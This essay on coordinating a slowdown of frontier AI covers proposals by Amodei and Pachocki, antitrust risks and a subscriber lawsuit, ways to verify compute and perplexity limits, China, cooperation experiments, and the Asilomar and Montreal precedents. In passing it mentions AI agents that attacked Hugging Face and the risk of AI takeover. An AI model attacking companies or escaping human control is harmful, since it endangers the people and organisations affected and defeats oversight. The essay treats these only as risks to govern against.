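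The statement attracted so much support partly because it left the hardest questions open, including whether to slow down at all. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that warns about extinction from AI, complained that readers would take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean models that hack companies, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Zvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it. But the signatories still had to settle when to slow down, by how much, and who would check.

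Amodei took up these questions on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, he argued, if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps:

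- Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". He later said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative would not have prevented the July incident, because one of the two models was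 an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

President Trump and Chinese state media dismissed the idea within days, and four AI subscribers sued. The companies then did little in public about a common limit until 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to define one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until researchers reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their reasoning. The developers would then agree on the next limit. Altman called the post OpenAI's most important publication in a while, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

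That month Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would avoid several of the difficulties of a private agreement.

### When slowing down looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever reasons the companies give. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a promise by rivals to develop or release fewer models could count as a limit on output.

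Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing to the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the market, but a cautious company lawyer would not rely on that.

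The legal risk depends on how a pause works. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume only after investigating the problem and adding adequate safeguards. The table lists the four versions of this scheme alongside Felstead's view of the antitrust risk.

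| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other developers | High |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Medium |
| Legal duty | A statute | Very low |

The features that would make a pause credible also make it look like a cartel. Signed terms, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

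Five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California want developers to reach a joint agreement anyway. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which they would negotiate together and independent third parties could verify. The lawmakers argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their support may help developers politically, but it does not protect them in court, because a state can shield a private agreement from federal antitrust law only by clearly authorising and actively supervising it.

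The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and companies that notify the government of a venture pay only for the actual harm if they lose a case, instead of three times as much. Frontier developers could probably use the act to build safety tests together. But its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research, and a pacing agreement would restrict that research. The law firm Holland & Knight concludes that the act gives "only partial protection", and that a court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety, with each company choosing its own timeline, very differently from an agreement to slow down together.

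Rivals who agree to slow down risk being sued. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers across the country, and argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly gives customers less for their money. They cite the replies to Amodei's essay as evidence of coordination, which they say began with the July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or asking the government for regulation or an exemption (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*).

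The court has not decided whether the companies did anything wrong. In October, Koenig reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026) that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. By 16 November a judge had refused to let the company separate, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026).

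The plaintiffs may struggle to show that an agreement exists. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an agreement, not only similar behaviour by competitors. Altman, Musk and Hassabis praised an essay that said some kinds of coordination would need government support, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Their statements look more like a shared opinion than a deal. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from making a real deal. If a binding slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $5 a month each for a year, the damages would be $1.2 billion, which a court could triple to $3.6 billion.

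Executives disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both are probably right, but about different steps. A developer can admit evaluators or publish test results without promises from its rivals. A common limit on training depends on mutual promises, so developers would be wise to get permission first. Felstead would prefer a statute that requires pauses, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring, but sees no sign of one soon, and warns that a broad exemption could shield ordinary collusion.

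### What rivals would have to see

Even with legal permission to coordinate, developers would need a way to check whether their rivals were keeping their promises. Anthropic has said that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Each of these requires information about work that companies normally keep secret, especially models they use only internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop pacing themselves if rivals can hide their progress for too long.

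Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI developers regularly disclose how much computing power they devote to each purpose and have an independent auditor verify the figures. Developers would then move computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and studying safety. In one of their examples, the share used to make AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by a year. They expect this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to prepare stronger measures.

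A cap like this would be fairly easy to understand, but it would limit computing rather than progress. If a developer cut the share of its computing used for research from 64% to 19%, then found methods 3.4 times as efficient, it would return to its old pace. AI that is good at research makes such improvements more likely.

Pachocki wants to measure progress more directly, using perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a small piece of text), so a lower score is better. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68.

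Developers cannot compare their scores directly, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens, its error per token is 0.70. If the other divides it into 182 tokens, its error per token is 0.50. Under a limit of 0.69, the first model could be trained further, but the second would already have passed the limit. Measuring the error per character would solve this problem, but the scores would still depend on which texts the companies used for training and testing.

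Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it covers pretraining but not what a model gains from later training or from reasoning before it answers. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming nearly three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI during those years. Mint's *Explained* lists this omission among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits, which may be why he wants to base the limits on "other measurements" too.

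Each of these methods requires companies to reveal something valuable. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Exchanging such information directly could also strengthen an antitrust case against rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an independent third party could notify developers of a failed test instead. An auditor could also tell developers whether they were all within the limit without revealing how any of them had met it. The auditor would still need wide access. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully provided the access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

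### Developers and countries outside the deal

Companies that stay outside an agreement can catch up while its members hold back. Openly downloadable models make the problem worse. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers restrict access to any model that resembles one that failed its tests, but developers can't do this once people have downloaded copies. They therefore want participants not to release frontier models openly at all, which gives companies whose business depends on open models little reason to join.

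China is the outsider that American developers worry about most, and Amodei's support for chip export controls gives China little reason to trust his plan. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

An American slowdown might help China less than people fear. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose a Chinese developer is a year behind and half its progress comes from American work. If American developers stopped for a year, the Chinese developer would gain about six months on them, not twelve. It would gain more if it became better at its own research.

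Governments also have some power over developers that refuse to join an agreement. Frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls a significant source of leverage. Governments could deny chips to a developer that ignored an agreed limit. Such a limit would be easier for China to accept if it could get more chips by complying, but current American policy does not offer that exchange.

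### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

Critics in the United States suspect the companies' motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing for the share sale, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei gave them some grounds for suspicion by writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

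Amodei's defenders can reply that a convenient warning may still be true. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value and still finds problems with the plan, so judging it does not require knowing Amodei's motives. Amodei's later proposals also fit poorly with an attempt to shield Anthropic from competition or blame. In November he asked for a federal law that would mostly leave states free to set stricter rules, and opposed any reduction in companies' liability for the harm they cause. Zvi, who is often critical of Amodei, agrees with him on both points.

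Whether pacing favours the leader depends mostly on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading developer has a capability of 100, its rival has 80, and both normally gain 10 a year. If everyone has to stop at 100, the rival catches up in two years. If everyone may gain only 5 a year, the leader stays 20 ahead. Pachocki's proposal is closer to the first kind of limit, and the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's September essay are closer to the second. Both could hurt a new company if compliance is expensive, but it is much harder to describe a fixed cap on capability as favouring the leader.

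### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Rivals can trust each other and still fail to cooperate if they do not know how much restraint is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten (*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, 2012). Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that a catastrophe could reduce. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, the catastrophe occurred and each member lost €15. Students could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

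Most groups that knew the threshold bought enough chips to avoid the loss. Groups also did well when the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups typically bought fewer than 100, which made the loss certain.

The students' incentives explain the difference. When the threshold is 150, each member can buy 15 chips for €6. If the other nine do so, a member who buys none saves less than €6 but loses €15, so cooperating is the better choice, and the game is something like a stag hunt. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip after the hundredth reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back, for a total of €0.20 on a chip priced at €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. All ten would therefore be better off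 if everyone bought 20 chips, but each gains by buying fewer, so uncertainty about the threshold makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

AI developers are in a similar position, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before people could lose control of it. Better evidence of where the danger begins might help them cooperate more than more alarming estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. With the payoffs in this experiment, full cooperation can be an equilibrium once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in a second experiment in 2014. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost never did when it was wide.

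Pachocki does not know what capabilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or whether they will be catastrophic. Under his proposal, developers could still agree to stop at 0.70, just as drivers can obey a speed limit without knowing the speed at which they would crash. The experiment suggests that announcing such a target would not be enough, since the students could announce one too. Developers would also need someone to check compliance and a penalty for going further.

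The results may be too pessimistic about people who believe extinction is possible. If each student had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15, buying another chip would have been worth it even with the wide range. Developers who take the worst outcomes seriously might be willing to slow down without knowing the threshold, if they think their own restraint makes a difference.

### Promises that depend on other promises

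A developer that does not want to slow down alone can promise to do so if others do. Anthropic made such a commitment in June 2026, writing that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The developer gives up little if nobody else joins. But if every company makes the same promise and waits for the others, they can all keep their word without anyone slowing down. Somebody has to collect the promises and announce a starting date once there are enough of them.

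Deciding how many are enough is hard. The table shows an invented case with five developers, in which each developer that slows down loses 3 but gives all five, including itself, a benefit of 1.

| Developers that slow down | Gain for each of them | Gain for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | None left |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | None | 0 |

If the agreement starts only when all five developers have signed, each has good reason to sign, because refusing would leave it with 0 instead of 2. But a single developer that does not believe in the danger can block the agreement. If four signatures are enough, the agreement can start despite one refusal, but each developer would prefer to be the one that refuses, because it would get 4 instead of 2. A penalty of more than 2 for refusing would remove that incentive.

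Coordinated pausing is also a conditional commitment, but a failed safety test triggers it. A developer that reports its own model is dangerous is at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors have to stop similar work too. But a developer that is falling behind might welcome a pause and exaggerate a bad result. Independent testers would reduce this risk, but they would still need to know what counts as failure. Alaga and Schuett call the choice of threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme, and they leave it open.

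### Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol

Two earlier agreements show that people can restrain a risky technology before they fully understand the danger. The first came from the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists ended their pause in recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different organisms. The second was the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans.

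| | Asilomar | Montreal Protocol | Pacing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Scientists, mostly with public funding | About two dozen countries at first, later all of them | A few companies, then rival states |
| What they gave up | Some experiments, mostly for a short time | Half their CFCs within about a decade, later nearly all | Speed in their main business |
| Where the danger began | Unknown | Unknown, but every cut helped | Unknown |
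| How others could check | Publications and grant conditions | Production reports and measurements of the air | Evaluators and audits, mostly untried |
| Pressure on outsiders | Loss of public grants | Trade restrictions | Limits on chip exports |

About 150 people attended the Asilomar conference. For more dangerous experiments, their rules required stricter precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The rules also postponed the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, turned similar rules into conditions for its grants.

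The scientists at Asilomar did not know where the danger began either, but caution required little sacrifice from them. They paused some experiments and had almost no products to lose. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions should seek agreement on a new technology early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. By that standard, AI developers are trying to reach agreement several years late.

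The Montreal Protocol is a closer comparison because it imposed costs on a large industry, but those costs were small next to the benefits. According to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had been the only country to cut its CFCs, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies could also hope to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits before the treaty and promised in 1988 to stop making the chemicals. An AI developer has no obvious substitute to sell if it slows down.

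The protocol's negotiators also dealt with countries outside the treaty better than anyone has in AI. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no country had to act alone. Members then restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Proposals for pacing AI largely lack this combination of a penalty for staying out and help for joining.

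Verification was easier too, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Nobody can detect a secret training run by sampling the air, so an AI agreement would depend much more on access to companies' computers and records.

The negotiators began with a limit that was too weak to repair the ozone layer. The 1987 treaty required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but it allowed members to tighten the limits as evidence and substitutes improved. By 1992 they had agreed to end nearly all CFC production in those countries by 1996. Pachocki's plan for a series of limits could work similarly if developers can agree on the first one.
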